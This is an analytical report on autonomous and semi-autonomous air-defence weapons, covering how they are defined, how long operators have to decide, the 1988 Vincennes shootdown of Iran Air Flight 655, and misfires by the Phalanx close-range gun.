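# Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Weapons in Service: The Operational Record

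## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and how long its operator has to decide

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have had such weapons in service since about 1980, most of them to defend ships and bases. A radar detects an incoming missile or aircraft, a computer works out whether it looks like a threat, and a gun or launcher fires. A crew watches on screens and may or may not have to act before the weapon fires. Armed drones that search an area and dive on what they find have been in service since the 1990s. Cheap drones that steer themselves over the last stretch of their flight have since come into use in the war in Ukraine.

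Crews working with highly automated air defences have destroyed two airliners, in 1988 and 2020, and at least three jets belonging to their own side or its allies. In most of these cases a person either gave the order to fire or could in principle have stopped the shot. What that person could find out in the seconds available explains more of what happened than whether the weapon is called autonomous. The term still needs to be defined first, because people use it for quite different things.

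### The definitions

The usual starting point is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which most people cite as Directive 3000.09. It has three categories. An autonomous weapon is one that, once switched on, can pick its targets and attack them "without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon is one whose operator can step in and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

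With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person must select the target, which here means identifying the particular target or group to attack. The rest can be automatic, including finding and tracking objects, suggesting what they are, ranking them, timing the shot and steering the weapon in at the end (terminal guidance). Even a "fire and forget" missile whose seeker locks on only after launch belongs in this category, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that the seeker will detect only what the crew chose. Nobody could check that condition by examining the missile, because it depends on training and probability.

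The phrase "specific group" is the vaguest part of the definition. The department's examples are a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla; a model of tank is too general to qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case in which a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive leaves it unclear whether the operator or the drones selected those targets.

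The directive may soon change. The Pentagon first issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum directing the Pentagon to rewrite it, Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The 90-day deadline passed in early September, and an opinion piece published that week, the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, still treated the new version as forthcoming. The 2023 definitions stand unless the Pentagon publishes a replacement.

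The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the Geneva Conventions, published a somewhat different definition in 2021. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person activates or launches the weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile". The user does not choose the specific object that gets hit, and may not know which it will be, or exactly when and where the strike will happen. This definition emphasises what triggers the attack and what the user knows, while the American one emphasises who selects the target. One result is that the ICRC regards mines as crude autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon expressly excludes them from its directive. The two definitions mostly agree on air defence. Under both, a weapon that selects and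 fires by itself is autonomous even if someone beside it can stop it.

Governments as a whole have taken longer to agree on a definition, and as late as March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had none. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, which set up a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS). The draft definition in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention, even if a human set the target parameters beforehand. The group finished its work on the night of September 4, 2026, and the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026) announced that the 128 states had agreed on the basic elements of a definition. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later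 told delegates that the report had been adopted by consensus, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. The elements leave open whether any agreement that eventually includes them would be binding.

### One system, two modes

Many air defence systems can work in two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after a person approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person vetoes the launch in time. Patriot, the American ground-based missile system, has both modes. Switching from semi-automatic to automatic moves the same radar, computer and missiles from the semi-autonomous category to the operator-supervised autonomous one, so whether such a system counts as an autonomous weapon often depends on which mode the crew was using at the time.

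The Department of Defense classifies a system with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Three senior officials must approve such a system before formal development and again before it enters service. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this special review if they defend crewed vehicles, ships or occupied bases against attacks that could overwhelm them through speed or numbers. The exemption covers only weapons used against "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people, though crewed aircraft count as equipment. Most American systems that have fired in automatic mode fit this description, so the special review mainly applies to other kinds of weapons. The exempt systems still go through ordinary testing and legal review.

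Some weapons can attack without an operator's approval but, by policy, are not used that way. The Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can search for targets, recognise them and carry out the whole attack. An operator still gives final approval for each target, according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive cited by Just Security. The directive can class such a drone as semi-autonomous because it defines that category by what a weapon is "intended" to attack. An outside observer who sees only the drone or its wreckage cannot tell which category it was in.

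Newspapers and officials more often talk about a human "in the loop" (roughly, approval) or "on the loop" (roughly, a veto). American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. An article in the defence journal War on the Rocks, by someone who worked on the directive's 2023 update, lists that belief among the myths about it, along with the idea that it bans autonomous weapons. Even a defence official said in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", as the news site NOTUS reported in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive actually requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that Liang notes has never been clearly defined. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016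 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. That is a fair point about weapons in general, but it gives an operator at a console very little guidance. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence has already weakened human control.

### An engagement from start to finish

An air defence engagement goes through roughly the same steps whatever the system.

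A sensor, usually a radar, *detects* an echo strong enough to stand out from noise, waves or birds. The computer joins successive echoes into a *track*, its record of one object's position, speed, height and heading. It may mistakenly swap the records of two aircraft that cross, or create two records for one aircraft. The next step is to *classify* the object as a missile, jet, helicopter or drone, mostly from its speed, its height and the size of its echo. *Identifying* it means establishing whose it is, which is a separate problem because a correct "jet, climbing, 400 knots" fits an enemy bomber, a friendly fighter and a charter airliner. Then a person or a machine *decides*, the weapon *fires*, and there may be a last chance to *abort*. Some missiles accept a self-destruct command in flight, and some lose their target if the crew cuts off the radar beam that guides them, but neither method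 works with shells.

| Step | What a person can do under approval | What a person can do under a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Choose beforehand which sectors the sensors search | The same |
| Track | Delete or merge false tracks | The same, if there is time |
| Classify | Correct the computer's label | The same, if there is time |
| Identify | Check radio codes, flight schedules and voice radio, then change the label | The same, if there is time; marking a track as friendly keeps the system from firing at it |
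| Decide | Say yes; doing nothing means no shot | Say no; doing nothing means a shot |
| Fire | Press the button or release the system to fire | Order it to hold, up to the moment of launch |
| Abort | Destroy or misdirect the missile, if its design allows | The same, and often the only chance left |

The two arrangements differ mainly in the row for deciding. If the crew freezes or is looking at another screen, a weapon that needs approval lets the attacker through, while one that fires unless vetoed shoots. The columns are nearly alike in the other rows. The person who approves a shot usually sees a track that a computer has already assembled and labelled, so their approval adds little if the label is wrong and nobody has time to check it.

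Identification relies heavily on IFF, short for identification friend or foe. A radio on the ship or launcher sends a coded query, and a transponder on the aircraft sends back a coded reply. Military aircraft can reply in encrypted modes that an enemy should not be able to imitate. Civil airliners reply in an open mode with a four-digit code assigned by air traffic control. IFF can only identify friends. A valid encrypted reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply proves very little, because the transponder may be broken, switched off, or loaded with yesterday's codes, or the aircraft may belong to a neutral country. The interrogating side can also fail to send the query, miss the reply, or assign one aircraft's reply to another aircraft's track.

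What a crew may do about a silent track depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that say when and at what a unit may fire. In US and NATO air defence units, "weapons free" means they may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly, "weapons tight" only at what they have identified as hostile, and "weapons hold" only in self-defence or on a direct order. The same unidentified aircraft can therefore be a legitimate target under one setting and off limits under another. In automatic mode, someone has to enter part of these rules into the machine as numbers, and so decides what it will shoot at before anyone has seen the object. The rules might cover, for example, anything that comes from a given sector, above a given speed, on a course towards the ship.

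Strict rules protect airliners but expose the crew to attack, and loose rules do the opposite. The Department of Defense acknowledges this trade-off in its directive, where it calls for reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives" and adds that never firing is not the aim. The Department uses "unintended engagement" to mean force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term does not clearly fit cases where a crew fires at the aircraft it meant to hit but has misidentified it. A better word for such cases is "misengagement", meaning an attack on something the operators would not have attacked had they known what it was. A misengagement against one's own side or an ally is friendly fire.

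### The decision window

The time for all this is limited, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. The decision window is the time between the system's first usable warning and the last moment at which a human decision can still change the outcome. For a crew that must approve a shot against something flying straight at it:

$$W=\frac{R_d-R_i}{v}-t_c-t_f$$

Here $R_d$ is the range at which the sensor detects the threat, and $R_i$ is the latest intercept range, the closest distance at which destroying the threat is still useful. (A missile that breaks up too near a ship can still shower it with burning debris.) The threat's speed is $v$, so the fraction is the time it takes to fly from $R_d$ to $R_i$. The system needs $t_c$ seconds to classify the object, and the crew has nothing to judge until then. The interceptor needs $t_f$ seconds to reach the meeting point, so it must launch $t_f$ seconds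 before the threat reaches $R_i$. The operator has the time left after subtracting $t_c$ and $t_f$ from the fraction.

In an illustrative case, the radar detects a missile at 27 km, the latest useful intercept is at 9 km, and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound. It covers the 18 km between those points in 60 seconds. Classification takes 10 seconds and the interceptor's flight takes 15, which leaves the operator 35 seconds to notice the track, read it, query its IFF, perhaps call it on the radio or ask a superior, and decide.

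If the missile flies at about 900 metres a second, as some supersonic anti-ship missiles do, it covers the 18 km in 20 seconds. Classification and interceptor flight still take 25 seconds, so the window is −5 seconds, too short even for an automatic launch. An interceptor that averages 600 metres a second (9 km in 15 seconds) and launches the instant classification ends would meet the missile at about 7 km, inside the line. Automatic mode can stop the missile in time only if the machine also classifies faster. Cutting classification from 10 seconds to 3 would leave 2 seconds, enough for a computer to decide but not a person. With 10-second classification, the window shrinks to zero at a missile speed of 720 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound.

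Because the earth is curved, a radar 20 metres above the sea can't detect a missile 5 metres above it until the missile is a little over 27 km away, however powerful the transmitter. Raising the radar extends that range, but a stronger radar would not necessarily help. If an aircraft overhead shared its radar data and doubled the detection range to 54 km, the operator would have 25 seconds to make a decision about the fast missile.

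The formula overstates the operator's time in several ways. It assumes one threat, a straight course and a first shot that hits. If two missiles arrive together, the operator has the same 35 seconds to deal with both. The formula also assumes that the system needs approval to fire. If the operator has only a veto, the time may be much shorter, because the system need not wait until the last useful moment. In the slow example, a system that fires as soon as it has classified the target launches after 10 seconds, leaving the operator none of the 35 seconds before the shot. The interceptor would meet the target about 27 seconds later, at around 16 km, and until then the operator could still destroy the interceptor if it accepts a destruct command. With a gun, the operator has almost nothing left to decide after the shot. The Pentagon's definition of a supervised weapon requires that an operator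 can end an attack before unacceptable damage occurs. A stop button that nobody can reach in time does not meet that requirement in practice, but the directive does not specify how many seconds the operator must have.

Slower aircraft leave the operator more time. For an airliner flying at 250 metres a second and tracked by radar from 100 km, the same calculation gives more than five and a half minutes. The crew must also classify the aircraft in that time. If this takes four minutes, they have less than two left to decide what to do.

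### How common these systems are, and how much anyone outside knows

In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted at least 89 states with air defence systems that have an automatic mode. The count is now nine years old, and it does not show how often operators switch to that mode.

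The public record of how these weapons have been used is thin and lopsided, in large part because of secrecy. Armed forces classify detection ranges, reaction times and rules of engagement because these are what an attacker would most like to know, and they tend to black out the same details when they publish an inquiry. The terms of the formula above are seldom public for any real engagement. The Pentagon's senior review of weapons is also hard to see from outside. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019, and when the 2023 directive came out, it was unclear to outsiders whether any ever had. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon refused to comment on reviews of particular weapons.

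Manufacturers talk more freely, but according to Just Security, they often describe a product in whatever terms win contracts. They can call the same drone "autonomous" to a buyer who wants speed and "under the command of an operator" to one who worries about the law. A brochure is decent evidence of what the maker wants people to think a weapon can do, weaker evidence of what it can do, and hardly any evidence of how a crew used it in a war.

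When a crew shoots down an airliner, there are bodies, recordings, a foreign government involved and an inquiry that may run to hundreds of pages, whereas shooting down a missile usually leads only to a press release. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot from the known cases about how wrong decisions happen, but very little about how often, because they don't know the total number of engagements. In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft law that would, among other things, set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Liang says its path through Congress is uncertain. Even if it passes, outsiders may not get access to the repository.

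Near misses would be the most useful entries. If an operator sees that the computer has mislabelled a friendly jet and stops the shot with three seconds left, the veto has served its purpose. Such cases leave no wreckage and rarely lead to an inquiry, so the successes of human supervision are probably the worst-documented part of the record.

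## The cruiser Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes fired two missiles at Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The plane, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai. The ship's crew thought it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward them, but the ship's computer showed it climbing throughout and answering IFF queries with a civilian code. Several people had to approve the shot before the ship could fire.

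Most of what outsiders know about those minutes comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), commonly called the Fogarty report after Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry. His investigators had the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar tracks, the IFF replies and most of the buttons that operators pressed. The crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes that Fogarty brought in a psychiatrist and a physiologist to help explain why. The tapes don't show what the captain and his two closest advisers called up on their own consoles.

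### What Aegis does, and how the crew had set it

Aegis is the combat system of the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers, including the cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down an American jet in 2024. Its radar follows many objects at once. One computer combines the radar tracks with IFF replies and with tracks sent by other ships over a data link, and another prepares missile shots. The system does not identify an aircraft's type. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the report that nobody had ever advertised it as able to do so. On the Vincennes, the radar operators couldn't even tell a large aircraft from a small one.

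How much Aegis does by itself depends on the rules the crew enter beforehand and the setting they choose. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the manual setting, the crew direct each engagement. In the semi-automatic setting, the computer works out how to hit the target and the crew decide whether to fire. Auto SM (named after the Navy's Standard missile) automates more of the steps, but somebody must still act before it fires. In Auto-Special, Aegis fires at whatever matches the rules unless the crew veto it. Scharre was writing about much later ships, and the settings in 1988 may have been different. But Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024), an academic study of software in military accidents, also describes the Aegis of that time as capable of high automation from tracking to firing.

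The setting the Vincennes was using has to be inferred from the button log, because censors blacked out the first entry in Fogarty's list of the rules in force that day. The missile operator pressed a button to request a guidance radar more than 20 times, and the system rejected each request because the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had not finished authorising the shot. The coordinator, who had not completed his qualification for that post, kept pressing "engage" and getting a message to select a weapon. At 10:24:05 local time the captain, Will Rogers, turned a firing key. Three seconds later the coordinator pressed the right button. The missile operator asked aloud for confirmation, got it, and pressed "firing authorize" at 10:24:19. The first missile launched three seconds later.

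Firing took a key, a spoken confirmation and several buttons, none of which the ship would have needed in automatic mode. The crew were therefore using a setting that required approval, though the log doesn't show which one. (The ship's one working Phalanx, an automatic gun for close-range defence, was in its automatic mode, but with "hold fire" on.) The approval was very explicit, but the steps only tested whether the crew meant to fire, not whether they were right about the target.

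### From take-off to launch

The Vincennes had been fighting Iranian gunboats for about four minutes when the airliner took off. The cruiser and the frigate Elmer Montgomery had opened fire at 10:13, after one group of boats shot at the cruiser's helicopter. During the fight the cruiser entered Iranian territorial waters, a finding that a more heavily censored version of the report leaves blank. The crew also had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate Stark by mistake the year before. Iranian fighters had flown during a battle with the US Navy in April, intelligence had warned of trouble around the Fourth of July, and Iran had just moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft share.

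Flight 655 left that airfield at 10:17. When the track appeared, one operator checked the airline timetable at his console, but it listed the departure as 9:50. A standing order required American ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy", and another operator did so. Aegis had a rule that day for applying such a label automatically, but the rule covered only objects above 55,000 feet flying faster than 1,150 knots. The table lists the system's record alongside the crew's actions, with distances from the ship in nautical miles.

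| Local time | Distance | What the system recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet; civilian code 6760 | Labelled the track "unknown assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet; still only code 6760 | Reported a military code and a possible F-14, and tagged the track as one on the large screens |
| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | Told headquarters they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away; one officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft |
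| 10:22 | 20 | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Held fire on the captain's decision; some later remembered a descent |
| 10:23 | 16 | 11,230 feet | Began reporting a descent late in this minute |
| 10:24:00 | 12 | 12,370 feet, 380 knots | Captain turned the key five seconds later |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet, 383 knots | First missile hit |

An officer jumped up to suggest that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge the suggestion, but nobody seems to have followed it up.

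Rogers and his superiors gave a lot of weight to the aircraft's failure to answer repeated radio warnings. Fogarty's investigators thought the pilots probably weren't listening to the distress frequency, because they had a take-off to fly and two sets of air traffic controllers to talk to. The warnings also addressed an unidentified aircraft by its course and speed, so any pilot who heard them had to work out whether his own aircraft was meant. The ship could not easily try another channel, because American ships in the Gulf had a single radio for the civilian band, tuned to the distress frequency, and changing its preset channels could take more than an hour.

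By the decision-window formula, the crew had several minutes to decide. The airliner took about seven minutes to get from first detection to the 10-mile mark. Rogers believed his missiles were less likely to work inside that range. The crew spent about three of those minutes wrongly identifying the plane as an F-14. Rogers then had roughly three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and for much of that time he was watching the gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun. To aim its other gun, the ship made a hard turn at 30 knots that threw books and equipment off the desks in the control room. General George Crist of US Central Command, who reviewed the report before Crowe did, estimated that the captain's real decision window was less than a minute.

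### A military code from somewhere else

The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 because of an IFF (identification friend or foe) reading. The ship had intelligence that Iranian F-14s replied with the military Mode II code 1100. At about 10:20 the operator in charge of identification saw that code on his set and announced it. The airliner never sent that code, as Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode II equipment, and the main Aegis computer logged only the civilian Mode III code from take-off until the missiles hit.

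The operator was reading a separate box, and Fogarty's explanation depends on how it works. The box picks up replies only from within a set band of distance, called the range gate. The operator had set the gate on the airfield at Bandar Abbas when he selected the airliner at take-off, and he left the aircraft selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved towards the ship, but the gate has to be moved by hand and stayed where it was, so he was in effect still querying the airfield. A military aircraft parked there could have replied, and atmospheric conditions that morning were trapping radio signals near the sea surface and carrying them unusually far.

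Nobody ever identified the aircraft that replied, so this is an inference, but it fits the evidence well. It explains why the code appeared only once or twice and never entered the main system. The crew were also using IFF to identify an enemy from a code that other Iranian military aircraft could also have sent. After the announcement, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, queried the aircraft again and got only the civilian code, but he remained convinced that it was an F-14.

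### The track number that moved

Aegis also changed the airliner's track number. The Vincennes had called it 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, had called it 4131. At 10:18 the cruiser's computer matched the two records and kept the number from the Sides. Three minutes later the British destroyer Manchester joined the data link, and 4474 reappeared as the number of a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away over the Gulf of Oman. The tapes record all of this. Fogarty's team found that two aircraft had never shared the number 4131 and ruled out a mix-up of that kind.

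The idea that the reused number, 4474, misled the crew came later, from Kristen Ann Dotterway's 1992 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, which Ding summarises. In this account, someone on the Vincennes asked for an update on 4474, thinking the number still belonged to the Iranian aircraft, and got data for an American aircraft on its way to land on a carrier. That would explain why several people believed the Iranian aircraft was descending.

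The tapes give the theory some support. One operator called up 4474 for five seconds at 10:22, when it belonged to an aircraft at 11,900 feet doing 448 knots. Crew members later remembered the airliner doing about 445 knots, although its recorded speed in the last minutes was around 380. But the system dropped 4474 forty seconds after the operator looked at it, by about 10:23:45 at the latest. The descent reports that reached the captain only began around then, so the later ones can't have come from a fresh look at 4474. An earlier look might have led someone to think the airliner was descending, but because of the gap in the tapes, nobody can say whether the captain or his advisers called up the number. Ding treats the theory as possible, which seems about right.

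### The descent that never happened

The altitudes that reached Rogers were correct until about 10:23:45. Then, with the airliner between 15 and 12 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began announcing over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. He testified that he repeated this at every break in the circuit's traffic, in case the officers forgot about the aircraft while they dealt with the boats. Towards the end he was shouting. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, Rogers decided to fire.

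Anyone at a suitable console could have checked the reported descent against a small readout of the selected aircraft's altitude, which was rising. The four large screens in front of the senior officers showed position, course and speed, but could not show live altitude. No display indicated whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so an operator had to remember an earlier altitude and compare. The senior air-warfare officer beside Captain Rogers had a readout directly in front of him. He reported the descent to Rogers as fact without looking at the readout, and later said that he had had no reason to doubt the people who reported it to him.

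One of Fogarty's explanations was that the petty officer may have swapped altitude and range, or called out only ranges, which his listeners took for altitudes. This is easy to believe, since a range that falls from 15 miles to 9 sounds much like an altitude that falls from 15,000 feet to 9,000. Some of the crew's other memories date from after the aircraft was hit. Several people remembered it at 7,800 feet and about six miles away, which was its position 33 seconds after the first missile hit, as it fell to the sea. Their figure of 445 knots may come from the same moment, which would remove one piece of evidence for the track-number theory.

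### Seeing an expected attack

The medical team arrived after the hearings had closed and proposed "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation. They suggested that once the petty officer was sure he was looking at an attacking F-14, he unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected. Fogarty adopted this as an opinion, in cautious terms ("appears to have", "may have played a major role"), and Crist called it the most reasonable explanation in the report. It would explain why the petty officer still believed the aircraft was a fighter after he checked and got a civilian code. It's harder to test than the explanation for the IFF reading, because nothing on a tape could disprove it.

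The organisation of the control room helped one man's error spread. For the Gulf deployment Rogers had moved his most trusted air-warfare officer to the seat beside him, which left the inexperienced coordinator as the person who would normally have checked such reports. Fogarty's team thought the petty officer saw the coordinator as a weak leader and took over the role himself. The officers believed their colleagues even though the machine had the right altitude, whereas in laboratory studies of automation bias people accept a machine's wrong answer too readily.

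Crowe was less sure of the psychological explanation. In his endorsement, he called the altitude error by far the most puzzling mistake and wrote that the investigators never satisfactorily reconciled it with the data. Three other crew members had supported the petty officer's belief, but Crowe could not tell whether they had reached it independently. He also doubted that the errors made much difference. Without the F-14 report, he argued, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as an assumed enemy. He thought a civilian code proved little, since an attacker could send one, and that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could attack whether it was climbing or not. Given what was in Rogers's mind, Crowe wrote, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". He held Iran principally responsible for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist had given one officer an administrative censure,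 but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

Crist thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal, and on this point he has the better case. When the aircraft reached 20 miles, Rogers had already been told it was an F-14, but he held his fire, partly because the ship had detected no radar signals from it. He changed his mind in the next two minutes, perhaps because of the shrinking distance, the reported descent or both, and the evidence doesn't show which. Fogarty himself wrote that the captain might not have fired had he relied on the computer's data alone. But if Crowe is right, the crew might have shot down an airliner that was late, silent and flying towards them even if every reading had been correct, which is a worse implication than he seems to have noticed. Crist did order a correction to the guidance that treated every track from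 Iran as an assumed enemy.

Operators on the frigate Sides had much the same signals to work with as those on the Vincennes, and some of them recognised an airliner. Two remembered reading a code in the 6700s and taking the aircraft for the regular flight that ships' crews nicknamed the "Haj" flight. They also remembered telling the officer in charge of the control room, who did not recall hearing it. An observer described growing excitement and yelling there about a commercial aircraft. The frigate's captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet, judged the aircraft no threat and turned his attention elsewhere. His reasons included its distance from his ship when it passed and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, so he had apparently not ruled out a fighter. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not flying at the Sides and the Sides was not fighting gunboats, which made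 it easier for the captain to decide that he didn't need to shoot.

### Was the error built in?

Ding thinks the investigators didn't look back far enough. In his view, decisions that contractors and procurement officials made in the 1970s set the crew up to fail, because the Navy's way of buying software gave its users almost no say until the design was fixed. His strongest evidence comes from Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer at RCA, which won the main Aegis contract in 1969. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with forerunners of Aegis, and he wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalls screaming at his boss about it. He says RCA wrote a specification and sent it to the Navy, which responded with one meeting of a few hours.

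Jaffe concedes that his managers had some good objections. Display space was short, and operators could be overwhelmed by information. The radar beam's vertical width would also have made the altitude's rate of change unreliable, so the arrow might sometimes have pointed the wrong way, which could be worse than having no arrow. His supervisor also said that the Navy had never asked for the feature. The account rests mainly on what Jaffe remembered when Ding interviewed him in 2023, nearly half a century after the argument.

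Some of Ding's other evidence is older and less likely to be shaped by hindsight. Months before the shootdown, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, had finished its interviews for a report on weapons testing. The auditors listed many limits on the Aegis tests, including the use of a land site that could not fire real missiles. They also found that crews could often guess when a test threat was coming and from where. This is good evidence that the Navy had not tested the system in confusing conditions, but it isn't direct evidence about the altitude display.

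The design account and the psychological account, scenario fulfilment, are more compatible than Ding suggests. Ding presents them as rivals and says that later work has undermined the psychological one. Stress and expectation may explain why one man called out a descent, and the displays help explain why nobody contradicted him. A climb indicator on the large screen would have shown Rogers that the aircraft was climbing without anyone having to look down at a console. It would not have corrected the false F-14 label, which came from the IFF box and was also a design problem.

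After reviewing the shootdown, Fogarty recommended that the Navy look into showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF box's range gate follow the selected aircraft. Crowe wanted the Navy to consider marking tracks on those screens as "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe says he had asked for in the 1970s. Fogarty and Crowe seem to have thought these faults could still be fixed, contrary to Ding's stronger claim that by the time a crew could train on Aegis, it was too late to fix the faults they found.

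## Phalanx and other automatic close-range guns

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20 mm gun with six rotating barrels, meant to shoot down missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. It entered service in 1980 and is one of the oldest weapons that meet the Pentagon's definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. The Vincennes could not launch a missile without its crew's approval, but its Phalanx could have fired by itself if it had not been set to "hold fire".

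The U.S. Navy describes Phalanx as the only close-range gun in service that can search, evaluate, track, fire and judge the result by itself. The Dutch Goalkeeper gun does much the same, so the claim depends on how one counts. According to NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, many similar guns depend on systems elsewhere on the ship, whereas Phalanx has everything in one mounting.

### How the gun finds and hits a target

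Phalanx has two radars. The search radar sweeps the area around the ship and measures the distance, bearing and speed of whatever it detects. The computer then checks whether each object is getting closer, whether its speed is within set limits, and whether it could hit the ship on its present heading or after a turn it is capable of making. An object that passes these tests counts as a threat. Phalanx does not query identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, so a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship can pass the same tests as an anti-ship missile.

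The second radar locks on to the threat, and the gun turns to follow it. Once the gun fires, this radar also tracks the outgoing rounds. The computer measures the angle by which they miss, shifts the aim by that amount and repeats until the rounds hit. Even an aiming error of one milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, puts a round one metre off at a range of 1,000 metres, which is enough to miss an Exocet, a French anti-ship missile whose body is about 35 centimetres across.

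The rounds leave the barrels at about 1,100 metres a second and are effective out to roughly 1,500 metres. If the gun has to destroy a missile at least 500 metres from the ship, to keep the worst of the debris away, its rounds have a little over three seconds to hit one flying at 300 metres a second. They have about one second to hit one flying at 900 metres a second, and a current Phalanx fires 75 rounds in that time. A round also takes about a second to travel a kilometre, so the gun may get hardly any chance to correct its aim against the faster missile.

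### What the crew decides

The crew arm the gun, choose its mode and can stop it from firing.

| Setting | What the gun does by itself | What a person must do before it fires |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-by | Nothing, although it has power | Change the mode |
| Manual | Searches, tracks and aims | Press the firing button |
| Automatic, with hold fire on | Searches, tracks and aims | Lift the hold |
| Automatic | Searches, tracks, aims and fires | Nothing |

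The search radar can detect a missile before it comes within effective range of the gun, so an operator who is watching may get a few seconds' warning. In that time the operator can press a button but can hardly find out whose aircraft is approaching. By the decision-window formula, a person has little or nothing left to decide once the gun has found a target, so the main human decision is the choice of mode, made minutes or hours earlier.

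Captain Glenn Brindel of the frigate Stark said in 1987 that he normally kept the ship's Phalanx gun in manual mode because in automatic it might shoot at low-flying aircraft that were not hostile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *No Time to Fire, U.S. Skipper Says*.

The current version, Block 1B, has an infrared camera and control stations where operators can look at a target before the gun fires, according to *Last line of defense*, a page by the manufacturer, RTX. This should help most with small boats, helicopters and slow drones, which the Navy also wants the gun to stop. A boat doing 20 metres a second takes 75 seconds to cross the gun's effective range, which gives an operator time to study the picture. The camera helps much less against a missile that crosses the same distance in five seconds.

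### Three misfires

In October 1989 the American amphibious ship El Paso was firing its Phalanx in an exercise about 80 miles off the coast of Virginia and North Carolina when rounds or fragments struck the assault ship Iwo Jima, killing Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the ship's navigator, and injuring another sailor. The usual account, which is less well documented than the casualties, is that the gun hit a target drone and then fired at it again as it fell, with the Iwo Jima in the line of fire. If so, the crew chose the drone as the target, but the gun's own threat test started the second burst. According to press reports, the Navy said at the time only that unidentified objects from the El Paso's gun had struck the two men.

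The Gulf War provides a clearer example of a gun selecting the wrong target. On 25 February 1991 the battleship Missouri was shelling the Kuwaiti coast with the frigate Jarrett two or three miles off its port side. The Missouri fired chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to confuse a missile's radar. The Jarrett's Phalanx was in automatic mode and fired a short burst at the chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* gives an estimate by the Missouri's former executive officer that about four rounds hit the ship. One went through thin metal and crossed an empty guest cabin, the others bounced off, and nobody was hurt. The Missouri was well beyond the gun's effective range, but the rounds can fly more than five kilometres.

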